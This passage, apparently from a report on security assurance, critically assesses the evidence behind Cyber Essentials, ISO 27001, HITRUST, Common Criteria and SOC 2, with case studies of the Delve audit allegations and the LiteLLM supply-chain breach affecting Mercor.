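DSIT commissioned Pye Tait Consulting to evaluate the scheme in 2023. The consultants surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one, and interviewed 33 of the holders. They mostly asked about opinions and practices, so the evaluation is better evidence about how firms use the certificate than about how many attacks it stops.

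Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the five controls without certification. If they were right, certification has almost no effect on claims, and the gap in claims mostly reflects the kind of firm that applies. DSIT gives two reasons for caution about this answer: these organisations may have been more inclined towards security to begin with, and they may be overconfident about what they would have done. The evidence for overconfidence is better. Organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their understanding of security as those that had, and some holders said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

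Certificate holders most often said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it (35%). These firms might be no more careful than their competitors, which would weaken the selection effect of careful firms choosing certification. But a contract requirement could also deter firms that know they would struggle to pass.

Among certificate holders, 69% said Cyber Essentials had made them more competitive, and 76% said it reduced the checks that customers asked of them. Only 8% had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from their suppliers, and 57% said this was too hard to judge. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, said in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* that low take-up made it difficult to know whether the scheme was value for money.

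The survey also included 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42%, or about 22 organisations, said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that a company can have a certified system for managing security and still lack some basic protections. They do not show whether ISO 27001 holders suffer fewer breaches. Buyers who see an ISO 27001 badge on an AI vendor's website should still ask about security updates and access control.

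### Why 98.5% overstates the protection

DSIT's evaluation also cites a study by Jose Such and colleagues as showing that the five controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities open to attack from the internet. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), the researchers invented four firms, each with its own network, and drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of about ten thousand real ones. They judged that 137 of the 200 could affect at least one of the firms. The five controls fully or partly mitigated 135 of those 137 (98.5%).

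This was a reasonable way to check that the controls address the right kinds of flaw, but Such and colleagues did not observe any real attacks. Woods and Seymour explain why the result would be lower in practice. Such's team assumed that firms install updates promptly, which many don't. They also gave every flaw the same weight, but only about 5% of known flaws are ever exploited, and attackers choose the ones that give them the most for the least effort.

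At that rate, attackers would use about 7 of the 137 flaws. The controls would deal with all 7 if neither of the two flaws they missed was among them, but only 5 (71%) if both were. The 98.5% figure would be the same in either case, and it counts partial mitigation as a success. It also leaves out attacks that need no software flaw, such as logging in with a stolen password.

### Separating cause from selection in Israel

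*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses a compulsory government survey that 2,020 Israeli firms answered in 2020 and 2021. The survey asked which of 20 precautions each firm took and whether it had needed to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months. Six basic precautions overlap with Cyber Essentials: strong passwords, regular updates, a second login factor, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption.

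In an initial comparison that adjusted for size, industry and internet use, firms with all six precautions were about 10 percentage points more likely to report an attack. The likely reason is that firms add precautions after an attack, or because they know they are attractive targets.

To get around this problem, the researchers used a cyber security directive that the Israeli government had issued in 2017. They needed something that changed firms' precautions but had no other connection with attacks, which economists call an instrumental variable. Of the 993 firms that knew about the directive, 384 said they had fully implemented it. Those firms were 15 percentage points more likely than the others to have all six precautions, and about 6 points less likely to report an attack. If the precautions explain the whole difference in attacks, then dividing the second number by the first gives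 their effect:

**0.058 ÷ 0.154 ≈ 0.38**

Adopting all six precautions would therefore cut the chance of an attack by about 38 percentage points. For the firms at greatest risk, which were large and used e-commerce and cloud services, the estimated chance falls from 80% to 42%.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The p-value was 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval runs from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase. The estimate also depends on the directive affecting attacks only through the six basic precautions. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, but a vigilant firm probably does many other things as well. Firms with all six precautions took 18 of the 20 on average, while the rest took 13, so the estimate may include the effect of the other precautions. The researchers argue that their figure is conservative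 because some firms will have implemented the directive after an attack, but that doesn't address the problem of vigilance.

The survey counted unsuccessful attempts as attacks, and only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an attack reported any harm. The survey also had no questions about certificates. The study supports the idea behind Cyber Essentials, that basic controls prevent attacks, but it doesn't show that paying for a certificate makes firms adopt those controls.

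One comparison in the study suggests that having the controls isn't enough. Among firms with all six precautions, 47% of those that had fully implemented the directive reported an attack, compared with 65% of those that hadn't. Gandal and colleagues' explanation is that firms in the second group probably added some precautions after an attack. Those firms may also have run the precautions less carefully.

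### How firms carry out a control

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academia, that related firms' security to what happened to them. The best predictor of trouble was the attack surface (the systems and services an outsider can reach), followed by how quickly a firm installed security updates. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, firms that hardened their systems, for example by removing services they didn't need, were 5.6 times less likely to make a claim. The next most effective control had about half that ratio. The 12.5-fold gap claimed for Cyber Essentials is more than twice the best result in Marsh's data, which is another reason to suspect that certified firms differ from other firms in more than certification.

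Marsh's figures also don't adjust for other differences between firms. Woods and Seymour illustrate the problem with another study, in which 69% of firms with a second login factor paid a ransom after an attack, compared with 81% of firms without one. A second login factor does nothing to restore locked files, so the firms that had one were probably better prepared in general.

Their main conclusion is that how a firm carries out a control matters more than whether it has one. Updates are the clearest case. Two firms can both truthfully say they install security updates, even if one updates every machine within two days and the other takes a month and misses an old, forgotten server. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with at least one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.7 times as likely to.

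Woods and Seymour infer that rules requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, and that governments should help firms run their security well, for instance by publishing lists of the flaws that attackers are using. Their advice to governments is easier to accept than their conclusion about rules. Few of the 18 studies were designed to establish cause, as Woods and Seymour acknowledge, and a requirement could do a lot of good at a firm that previously had no process for updates. Some certificate holders discovered gaps through Cyber Essentials, which is a small piece of evidence that this happens.

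Their argument does count against relying on the basic certificate for a whole year. The questionnaire records what a firm said on one date, and the Plus test covers a sample of systems once a year. But a firm has to keep updating quickly every week. According to Hinton, the NCSC expects a "patch wave", because AI is finding flaws faster and software makers will have to release more fixes. A customer would learn more by asking a supplier how long its last ten critical updates took and which machines missed them.

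## Breach and vulnerability records of certified hospitals, companies and products

The insurance figures for Cyber Essentials don't show how firms' claims changed after certification. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson used records of data breaches to study that kind of change at American hospitals.

### Hospitals that declared "meaningful use"

The US government offered hospitals money to adopt electronic health records and also wanted them to protect the data. Hospitals had to attest that they had met a set of "meaningful use" standards. This attestation is the hospital's own declaration, so it is closer to a self-assessed badge than to a SOC 2 report, and it is unrelated to hardware attestation.

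Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, examined data breaches at hospitals that declared they had reached Stage 1 of the standards. They used propensity score matching, which pairs each of these hospitals with others that looked about equally likely to make the declaration. They then compared how breaches changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences:

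**Effect = change among declaring hospitals − change among matched hospitals**

Suppose breaches fall from 8 to 6 per 100 declaring hospitals and rise from 5 to 6 per 100 matched hospitals. Comparing only the later rates would show no difference. Difference-in-differences gives −2 − 1 = −3, so the declaration would have prevented 3 breaches per 100 hospitals. The method removes any selection effect that stays constant over time.

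The results depended on the type of breach:

| Type of breach | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External | Fewer | No further improvement in the following year |
| Internal, accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal, malicious | No link | No link |

The early fall in external breaches is some of the best evidence that a security assurance can itself reduce breaches. Accidental breaches plausibly rose because staff make mistakes while they learn a new system. Hospitals may also have become better at noticing mistakes they used to miss.

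The programme combined security standards with new software, so the study can't show how much of either change came from the standards. Matching also can't account for other changes that coincided with the declaration, such as a better head of IT arriving. Because the hospitals declared their own compliance, the result provides little evidence about what an outside auditor adds.

Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 hospitals to estimate how breaches and compliance affected each other. Among hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. In a simple comparison, the compliant hospitals in this group would have had fewer breaches, and a reader could easily have wrongly concluded that compliance prevented them.

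### Owning security technology and using it

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and found 938 breaches. Hospitals that bought more security technologies, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners, were more likely to have a breach at the start, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The difference grew slightly over time, although the evidence for that growth was weak (p = 0.10).

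Their explanation is that some hospitals adopt IT practices *symbolically*, to satisfy regulators and the public, while others adopt them *substantively* and build them into daily work. They compare symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm sticker and no alarm. Since nobody can directly observe which kind of adoption a hospital has made, they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how each hospital's likelihood of a breach changed over the nine years. In the group they call symbolic, hospitals with more security technology became increasingly likely to have a breach. In the substantive group, the likelihood levelled off after 2006 but did not fall.

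Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller and older, to be for-profit or faith-based, and to belong to smaller hospital chains. Teaching hospitals were more often substantive adopters, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The model put hospitals in the symbolic group because their breaches were increasing, so it is circular to cite those breaches as proof that symbolic adoption is dangerous. The hospitals' characteristics offer some independent support, but small hospitals with little money could have more breaches for many other reasons.

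If the model fits the data, the symbolic group also can't have included more than about 5% of hospitals. In the model, its likelihood of a breach was 38 percentage points above the other group's by 2013, but only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. Angst and colleagues also counted a breach at a hospital chain against every hospital in the chain, so one incident could appear many times.

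The study still fits Woods and Seymour's conclusion about how firms implement their controls. An auditor who only confirms that a hospital owns an intrusion-detection system would give both kinds of hospital the same result.

### ISO 27001, SOC 2 and the stock market

No study seems to have isolated the effect of ISO 27001 or SOC 2 on later breaches, as Kwon and Johnson tried to do for meaningful use. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) says earlier research on ISO 27001 mostly examined why firms adopt it and what stops them, with a few studies of share prices and finances. *A Review of Empirical Literature in Information Security* (Sokol and Wang) describes ISO 27001 studies of company performance and the risk of a share-price crash after a breach.

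A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations using 40 major breaches. But a sample made up only of breached organisations can't show whether certification makes breaches rarer. Finding that 10 of the 40 were certified, for example, would be encouraging if half of all similar organisations were certified, but worrying if only a tenth were.

A proper study of whether certification reduces breaches would be difficult. According to Özmen and colleagues, an ISO 27001 certificate can cover anything from one local office to a whole corporation, so researchers would have to find out whether each breach happened inside the certified part. They would also need certification dates, which certification bodies are reluctant to share for competitive reasons. Without such a study, it would be unwise to assume that certification has a large effect, since 42% of the ISO 27001 holders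 in DSIT's small sample said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

Share prices are easier to collect. In *The stock market impact of information security investments*, Malliouris and Simpson (2019) calculated abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected without the news. These were positive around 145 Cyber Essentials certifications of large British companies and negative around 76 ISO 27001 certifications in various countries. Deane and colleagues had found the opposite for ISO 27001 in *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, which studied 111 announcements by American firms. The firms' shares gained an average of 0.72% more than expected over the day of the announcement and the day before.

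Even if the two studies had agreed, they would be evidence about expected profits, not security. Investors may buy shares because a certificate lets a company bid for government contracts, and they may sell because the certificate is expensive to keep or because they suspect the company is responding to an undisclosed breach.

### HITRUST's 99.62%

HITRUST, an American organisation that runs its own security certification, publishes a breach rate every year. About a quarter of its certificates are in healthcare. According to its *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 99.62% of certified environments did not report a breach in 2025. The figure was 99.36% in 2022 and 2023, and 99.41% in 2024. HITRUST attributes the low breach rate to detailed requirements, which it updates as attackers change their methods, and to its own review of every assessment.

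In 2025, 0.38% of certified environments had a reported breach. These environments are the particular systems that a company chose to have assessed, so the rate does not count data stolen from other parts of the company. Small changes in the rate deserve little weight, because the improvement from 2024 to 2025 amounts to only about two fewer breaches per 1,000 environments.

HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Its contracts require certified organisations to report them, outside assessors ask about them a year into the most demanding type of certification, and HITRUST searches public sources. This is much better than a voluntary survey. HITRUST's rules require an organisation to report a security event once it has confirmed the event or investigated it for 60 days.

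Those rules also let HITRUST suspend or revoke a certificate after a breach. According to a letter IBM publishes about its certified data centres, HITRUST may revoke the certification after a breach that IBM must report by law. This is a sensible way to protect customers, but it gives certified organisations a reason to delay confirming a breach or to decide that it happened outside the certified environment.

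Organizations may also have discovered some 2025 breaches too late for HITRUST to count them. HITRUST cites an IBM finding that healthcare breaches take 279 days to identify. At that pace, a hospital breached in October 2025 would discover the breach in July 2026, three months after HITRUST published its figure.

The biggest problem is HITRUST's comparison of its 0.38% with four surveys in which 40% or more of organisations reported a breach. One of them, the British government's survey, includes attacks as well as breaches in its 43%. Two of the others, as HITRUST describes them, asked whether a company had ever had a breach. The surveys also cover whole companies, while HITRUST's figure covers only selected systems.

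Angst and colleagues' data provide a more realistic baseline than the surveys. On average, about 2% of the hospitals they studied had a publicly reported breach each year, and few if any of them had been selected for good security. That is about five times HITRUST's 2025 rate, whereas the surveys suggest a hundredfold difference. The hospital data are old and count whole hospitals, so even the fivefold difference may partly reflect what each figure covers.

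HITRUST also checked the 50 largest healthcare breaches that the US health department published in 2025 and found none in a certified environment. This is a better test because it uses a public list, but interpreting it also requires knowing what share of the places where such breaches could happen were certified. If that share were 2%, there would be about a 36% chance of finding none among the 50 even if certification had no effect.

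HITRUST makes stronger claims in its marketing. In the press release for the report, HITRUST (2026) writes both that 99.62% of environments "did not report a security breach" and that they "remained breach-free". It also advertises "The Only Certification Proven to Work". The data do not establish this, because HITRUST has no comparison group of similar uncertified organisations.

Other figures in HITRUST's report are better evidence that certification changes something. An organisation can pass without fully meeting every requirement, but it may have to commit to a plan for fixing what is missing. In 2025, 65% of the most demanding assessments led to at least one such plan. Returning customers needed 11% fewer plans than the average customer at that level, and 50% fewer at the middle level. Some of the difference may come from weaker organisations dropping out, which HITRUST could check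 by following the same customers from one assessment to the next.

A-LIGN claims that certified organisations have about 50% fewer breaches, and that this holds for HITRUST certification. HITRUST's own comparison implies a reduction of about 99%, which is hard to reconcile with A-LIGN's figure. A-LIGN says its finding also holds for SOC 1, an auditor's report on controls that affect customers' financial statements. If SOC 1 holders have about as few breaches as holders of security certificates, a likely explanation is that well-run companies buy both. A-LIGN, which sells such audits, describes no adjustment for differences in how well companies are run.

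### How Common Criteria evaluates a product

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for certifying products such as operating systems, network equipment and the chips in identity cards. The vendor writes a security target, which defines the exact product to be evaluated, the security functions it should have and the checks it should undergo. An accredited laboratory tests the product against that document, and a national authority issues the certificate. The process can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

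The checks are grouped into evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the vendor has supplied more evidence and the laboratory has examined it more thoroughly, not that the product has stronger protections. At the highest levels the vendor must prove mathematically that the product's specification is sound, but doesn't have to prove that the code follows it.

The security target can also exclude important threats by assumption. A version of Windows earned an EAL4 certificate on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. The report for a certified network camera included the assumption that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the camera's local network. A buyer who read only the assurance level would not know about either assumption.

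### Known flaws in certified products

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) built software to check how many certified products had known security flaws. They collected the records of all 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates on the official Common Criteria website and compared them with the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue that lists the products and versions each flaw affects.

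Product names are often inconsistent, so the software looked for close matches with the same vendor, compatible version numbers and a similar name. When the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct. Because they chose strict matching rules, the software probably missed other affected products.

The software found at least one flaw for 88 active certificates (5%) and 274 archived ones (7%). These figures are almost certainly too low, because only 684 certificates matched any product in the database. More than half of those 684 had a known flaw, but that share may be too high for certified products in general, since the database exists to record products with flaws. About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified, so the laboratory could not have looked them up. The other 41% were already public, although the vendor may have fixed some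 of them in the version it submitted.

The researchers then tested whether products that were evaluated more strictly had fewer or milder flaws. They used a rank correlation, which is −1 if the most strictly evaluated products always have the fewest or mildest flaws, and 0 if there is no pattern. They left out smartcards because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. The table shows the overall evaluation level and the six requirements associated with milder flaws.

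| Requirement | What a higher grade means | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration management scope | The vendor tracks changes to more parts of the product | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management capabilities | The vendor controls versions more strictly | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | The laboratory searches harder for weaknesses | −0.08 | −0.34 |
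| Test coverage | The vendor's tests cover more of the product | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | The laboratory does more of its own testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | The vendor describes the product's interfaces more fully | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Overall assurance level | All of the checks are stricter | −0.02 | −0.28 |

The strictness of the requirements a product met had almost no relationship with its number of flaws, but products that met stricter requirements tended to have less severe flaws. This matters because a few severe flaws can do more damage than many minor ones. The correlations with severity were about −0.3, which leaves most of the variation unexplained, although Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship strong.

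These results don't establish that stricter evaluation prevents severe flaws, because vendors may seek high levels mainly for small, specialised products, in which severe flaws could be rarer anyway. The analysis also included no uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification at any level is better than none. The most common types of flaw, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it, were similar to those in open-source software.

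In the table, severity was slightly more strongly related to how hard the laboratory searched for weaknesses than to the overall level, so a buyer may want to ask about particular checks as well as the level.

### ROCA and certificates for fixed versions

In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA in chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key pair has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which must stay secret. Infineon's software chose the numbers behind the keys too predictably, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones and then forge the owner's signature.

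Chips with this software had passed Common Criteria evaluation years earlier. Janovsky and colleagues say that laboratories have a conflict of interest because vendors pay them, the same arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. They do not show that this conflict caused any laboratory to miss ROCA, a flaw in the mathematics of key generation that an honest laboratory could also have missed.

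Certificates also made it hard to find out who was affected. In June 2017 an Austrian health provider warned EU governments about two products from a company that builds on Infineon's chips, but did not name Infineon. Estonia's national identity cards had the same flaw, but the Estonian government did not learn of it until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

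The Estonian card and the two products in the warning used different certified chips that shared a software library. Following references from the two products' certificates leads to more than a hundred others, but not to the Estonian card's. To find that one, an investigator had to know which library was at fault and search for every certificate that mentioned it. Janovsky and colleagues' software linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to those.

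A product can also misuse a certified component. One certified smartcard had a flaw, called Minerva, that leaked information about its signing keys through small differences in timing. The card used a certified software toolkit that offered two sets of functions, one protected against some attacks of this kind and a faster one without protection. The card's makers probably chose the faster set by mistake.

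A certificate covers only the version of a product that the laboratory examined, so it doesn't automatically cover a version that corrects a flaw. If the change is minor, the vendor can add the new version to the certificate through a maintenance update. A major change needs more evaluation. Until that is finished, a customer whose rules require certified products has to choose between the certified version with a known flaw and the corrected version without a certificate. Hosted AI products change far more often than smartcards, so a certificate of this kind would go out of date much faster for them.

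Maintenance updates don't always solve security problems. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates that followed the discovery of a flaw. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so that the feature would stay switched off. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave their reasons only in an unpublished report.

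Authorities also seem to withdraw few certificates because of publicly known flaws. The researchers found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, which suggests early withdrawal, but only two of those products had a known flaw. A valid certificate therefore doesn't show that a product has no known flaws, and buyers should look up the exact version in a vulnerability database.

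## SOC 2 reports, the Delve allegations and the LiteLLM breach

Without a study of SOC 2 reports and later breaches, the available evidence includes two events from March 2026. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), accused a start-up of that name of giving customers SOC 2 reports whose conclusions were written before any auditor had seen the evidence. About a week later, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, widely used AI software whose maker had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. A company with an honest SOC 2 report can still suffer this kind of attack, so the alleged fraud may not explain the breach, and it matters what an auditor is supposed to check.

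### How an auditor produces a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants, sets the rules for SOC 2, and only a licensed accountant may sign a report. AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification. The accountant gives an opinion, which she says carries the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's financial statements.

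Suppose a company that sells an AI claims assistant to insurers commissions a Type II report. The work runs roughly as follows:

1. The company describes its product, the people and suppliers behind it, and its safeguards. It also decides which of five categories the audit will cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is the usual minimum.
2. The company lists its controls and matches them to the AICPA's *trust services criteria*, which set goals but leave the method to the company. One goal is that people lose access when they no longer need it. The company's control might be that IT staff close a leaver's accounts within one working day.
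3. The auditor designs a test for each control. For this one, the auditor needs a complete list of leavers, ideally from the payroll.
4. The auditor draws a sample, such as 25 of the year's 200 leavers, and compares each leaving date with the system's record of when the account closed.
5. The auditor writes down any exceptions, such as two accounts that stayed open for nine days.
6. The auditor gives an overall opinion. An *unqualified* opinion means that the description is fair and the controls met the criteria in all important respects. A *qualified* opinion means that they did so apart from certain stated problems, and an *adverse* opinion means that they did not. An auditor who can't get enough evidence declines to give an opinion.

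A Type I audit stops at the description and the design of the controls, so nobody samples the leavers.

An honest auditor can still miss problems. If the company forgot to close 10 of the 200 accounts, a random sample of 25 has about a 25% chance of including none of them. An auditor may also find problems and still give an unqualified opinion after deciding that another control, such as a monthly review of all accounts, made up for the two late closures.

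### Reading scope, exceptions and customer duties

An insurer reading a SOC 2 report should first check that the auditor's opinion covers the product it is buying, the right dates and the categories it cares about. According to DeepDelver, one Delve customer claimed in its report to have passed all five categories, but the report contained controls and tests only for security. If the audit period ended months ago, the vendor may offer a "bridge letter" saying that nothing important has changed since. The vendor's management writes this letter, and no auditor has tested it.

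Scope also depends on the vendor's suppliers. When a vendor runs its product on a large cloud provider, the auditor usually excludes the provider's controls and assumes that they work. The insurer then also needs the provider's own SOC 2 report.

The exceptions are near the back, in the list of controls, tests and results, often with a reply from management. The insurer should check how many cases the auditor tested and whether the failures affect its own data. It should also look for controls the auditor could not test because nothing had triggered them. If nobody used an incident plan during the audit period, the auditor's opinion can't show whether the plan works.

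The vendor also lists duties for its customers, called *complementary user entity controls*, and the auditor's opinion assumes that customers carry them out. For example, if the insurer is supposed to tell the vendor when an employee leaves but forgets, a former claims handler could still read policyholders' files even though the vendor's controls worked as described.

Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, suggests a more general check in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. He says readers should ask whether the report fits the particular system and whether the tests suit the controls. In a rushed audit, the examiner may have taken the client's word for things that needed testing.

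### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that prepares companies for audits and gathers the evidence for them. It went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in 2024, and the investment firm Insight Partners led a $32 million funding round in 2025. That December, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers, claiming that their confidential reports were fraudulent and had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Delve's chief executive replied that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but that the allegations were false and customers' reports remained valid.

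DeepDelver, who claims to work for one of those customers, studied the leaked files with people from other customers. The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II.

The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions. DeepDelver found that some customers' drafts already contained the tests, results and final opinion before those customers had filled in their company description, diagrams or signature. Meaningless test entries in the spreadsheet, such as a company called "sdf", also appeared in drafts, which suggests that a script had generated the drafts.

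DeepDelver also found nearly identical text across the reports. One awkwardly worded sentence about scanning devices was in 493 of the 494 reports. Customers who used different cloud providers had the same network description, with only the provider's name changed. According to all 259 Type II reports, the auditor could not test the same four controls because there had been no security incidents, no important staff changes, no cyber incidents and no departing customers. The statement about cyber incidents appeared beside a requirement to hold cyber insurance, which an auditor could test at any time by asking to see the policy.

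Customers could allegedly pass by accepting ready-made evidence. According to DeepDelver, Delve's platform supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, three prepared security incidents and a standard list of ten risks. Delve also allegedly recorded training, background checks and laptop security as complete for some employees at DeepDelver's company who had not completed their tasks.

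DeepDelver's company could also publish a security page for its own customers before doing any work. The page listed a vulnerability scan, a penetration test (a simulated attack by specialists) and data recovery drills. DeepDelver writes that the company later did the scan but never did the other two, and that it won business while the page was up.

Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the audit opinions, and that customers can choose their auditors. Delve also says that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. DeepDelver reports that Delve told one customer that a draft is only a starting point.

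### How far templates explain the reports

Templates could explain much of the shared wording. The audited company is responsible for the system description, and DeepDelver accepts that some other compliance firms help their customers write it. A template for board minutes is also harmless if the board meets and fills it in.

They are a much weaker explanation for the test results, which have to come from the auditor. Suppose every company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, and that these chances were independent. The chance that all 259 companies lost none would be:

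**0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017**

This is about 1 in 590,000, and start-ups probably lose customers more often than that.

DeepDelver compared the leaked drafts with signed reports to check whether auditors had later corrected the drafts, and found no differences in the text. In the example it describes in detail, the audit firm had added only a digital signature. If the other signed reports also matched their drafts, the auditors accepted results that somebody had prepared for them.

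DeepDelver contacted a director of one of the certification firms, who allegedly offered a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for less than $2,000 together. The price is another reason for doubt, because it would pay for very little skilled work.

However, DeepDelver is an anonymous, dissatisfied customer and admits that the company gave its own customers false answers about its security. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, since they should record who drew each sample and what they found.

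### How investors and customers reacted

Y Combinator removed Delve from its public list of companies, and Delve confirmed that the two had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment and then restored the main one. Neither step shows that the allegations are true, since investors may want to avoid bad publicity.

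Inc. reported that Delve customers, including the AI companies Wispr Flow and 11x, had announced moves to rival platforms. It also listed Lovable, which makes an AI coding tool, but Infinity Compliance reported that Lovable said it was not a Delve customer. Both accounts could be right if Lovable had already left.

DeepDelver's account of earlier sales is more useful for judging how SOC 2 reports work in practice. Quite a few large customers did not look at the report. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several sales because it could not honestly provide them. These stricter buyers only had to ask for the documents behind the claims, without proving that anyone had faked an audit.

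### From LiteLLM to Mercor

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets developers use many companies' AI models through one interface. Developers can download it from PyPI, a public library of packages for the programming language Python.

The attackers first compromised a security tool that LiteLLM's developers used to scan software for known flaws when preparing releases. This gave the attackers a way to get the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, and on 24 March 2026 they uploaded malicious versions to PyPI. LiteLLM said someone may have taken over a user's PyPI account to distribute the code, Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. LiteLLM released a clean version the following Monday.

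The malicious versions stole credentials from the systems that ran them, including database passwords, according to Strike Graph, a compliance company that competes with Delve. Mercor, a start-up reportedly valued at $10 billion that hires experts to help train AI models, confirmed that it was one of thousands of affected firms. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Strike Graph writes that attackers used the stolen credentials to move through Mercor's systems. The hacking gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. This was supposedly mostly recordings of job interviews and identity documents, along with source code and a user database. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer Smalley's questions about the claim.

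Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. In a lawsuit of 1 April, the plaintiff alleges that Mercor lacked basic protections and exposed the data of more than 40,000 people (Claim Depot, *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*). Three weeks later, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, Bindley (2026) reported in *USA*. Another case, listed by ComplianceHub.Wiki, names Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker as co-defendants.

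### What a genuine audit could have changed

Several ordinary controls could have interrupted this attack or limited the damage. The table compares them with what the SOC 2 criteria ask for.

| Stage of the attack | Control that could have helped | What SOC 2 asks for |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's developers ran the compromised scanner | Use a fixed version of the tool that someone has checked, and keep publishing credentials out of its reach | Manage risks from suppliers and limit access, with no rule about fixed versions |
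| Attackers published malicious versions | Make a second person approve each release, and use credentials that expire within minutes | Test and approve changes, with no limit on how long credentials last |
| Other firms installed them | Wait several days before using a new release | Prevent or detect malicious software, with no waiting period |
| The code collected credentials | Store few credentials on each machine and block unexpected outgoing connections | Limit access and watch for unusual activity |
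| Attackers moved through Mercor | Separate important systems, replace stolen credentials at once and delete old recordings | Limit access and respond to incidents; deletion matters mainly if the audit covers confidentiality or privacy |

The criteria cover every stage but don't require any of the specific controls in the middle column. The AICPA adds more detail in its *points of focus*. The versions updated in 2022 say that nobody should approve or test their own changes and that companies should test updates before using them. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company doesn't need a control for every point of focus. The company and its auditor decide whether its controls meet each criterion overall. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* therefore goes too far in calling the 2022 updates new requirements.

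A genuine audit could still have helped. If LiteLLM's maker had listed a rule that two people approve each release, an auditor could have asked for the approvals of the last 20 releases and might have found that one account could publish without a second person's approval. But if the maker had no such rule, the auditor could have accepted a different control, such as automatic tests before each release, which would not have stopped someone who had stolen the publishing credentials.

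For an audit to prevent an attack like this, it has to include the right control, the auditor has to find the weakness, and the company has to fix it in time. If the chances of these were 50%, 75% and 80%, a genuine audit would prevent 30% of such attacks:

**0.50 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.30**

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how even a fairly good audit could leave most of the risk in place.

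SOC 2 reports are also limited in scope. Software companies usually commission them for the hosted services they sell, but the attackers distributed malicious code through a free package. An audit of LiteLLM's hosted service might not have covered how its developers published that package. Most people who download free software also have no contract with its maker and never ask for a SOC 2 report, so a better report would have made little difference to them.

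Mercor and the other firms that installed LiteLLM could also have limited the damage. Woods and Seymour found that quick updating was one of the best signs of a secure firm, but a firm that installed LiteLLM's new version immediately was more exposed than one that waited a week. An auditor who checked only how fast a firm installs updates would have rated the more exposed firm higher. A sensible control would treat urgent security fixes differently from routine new releases.

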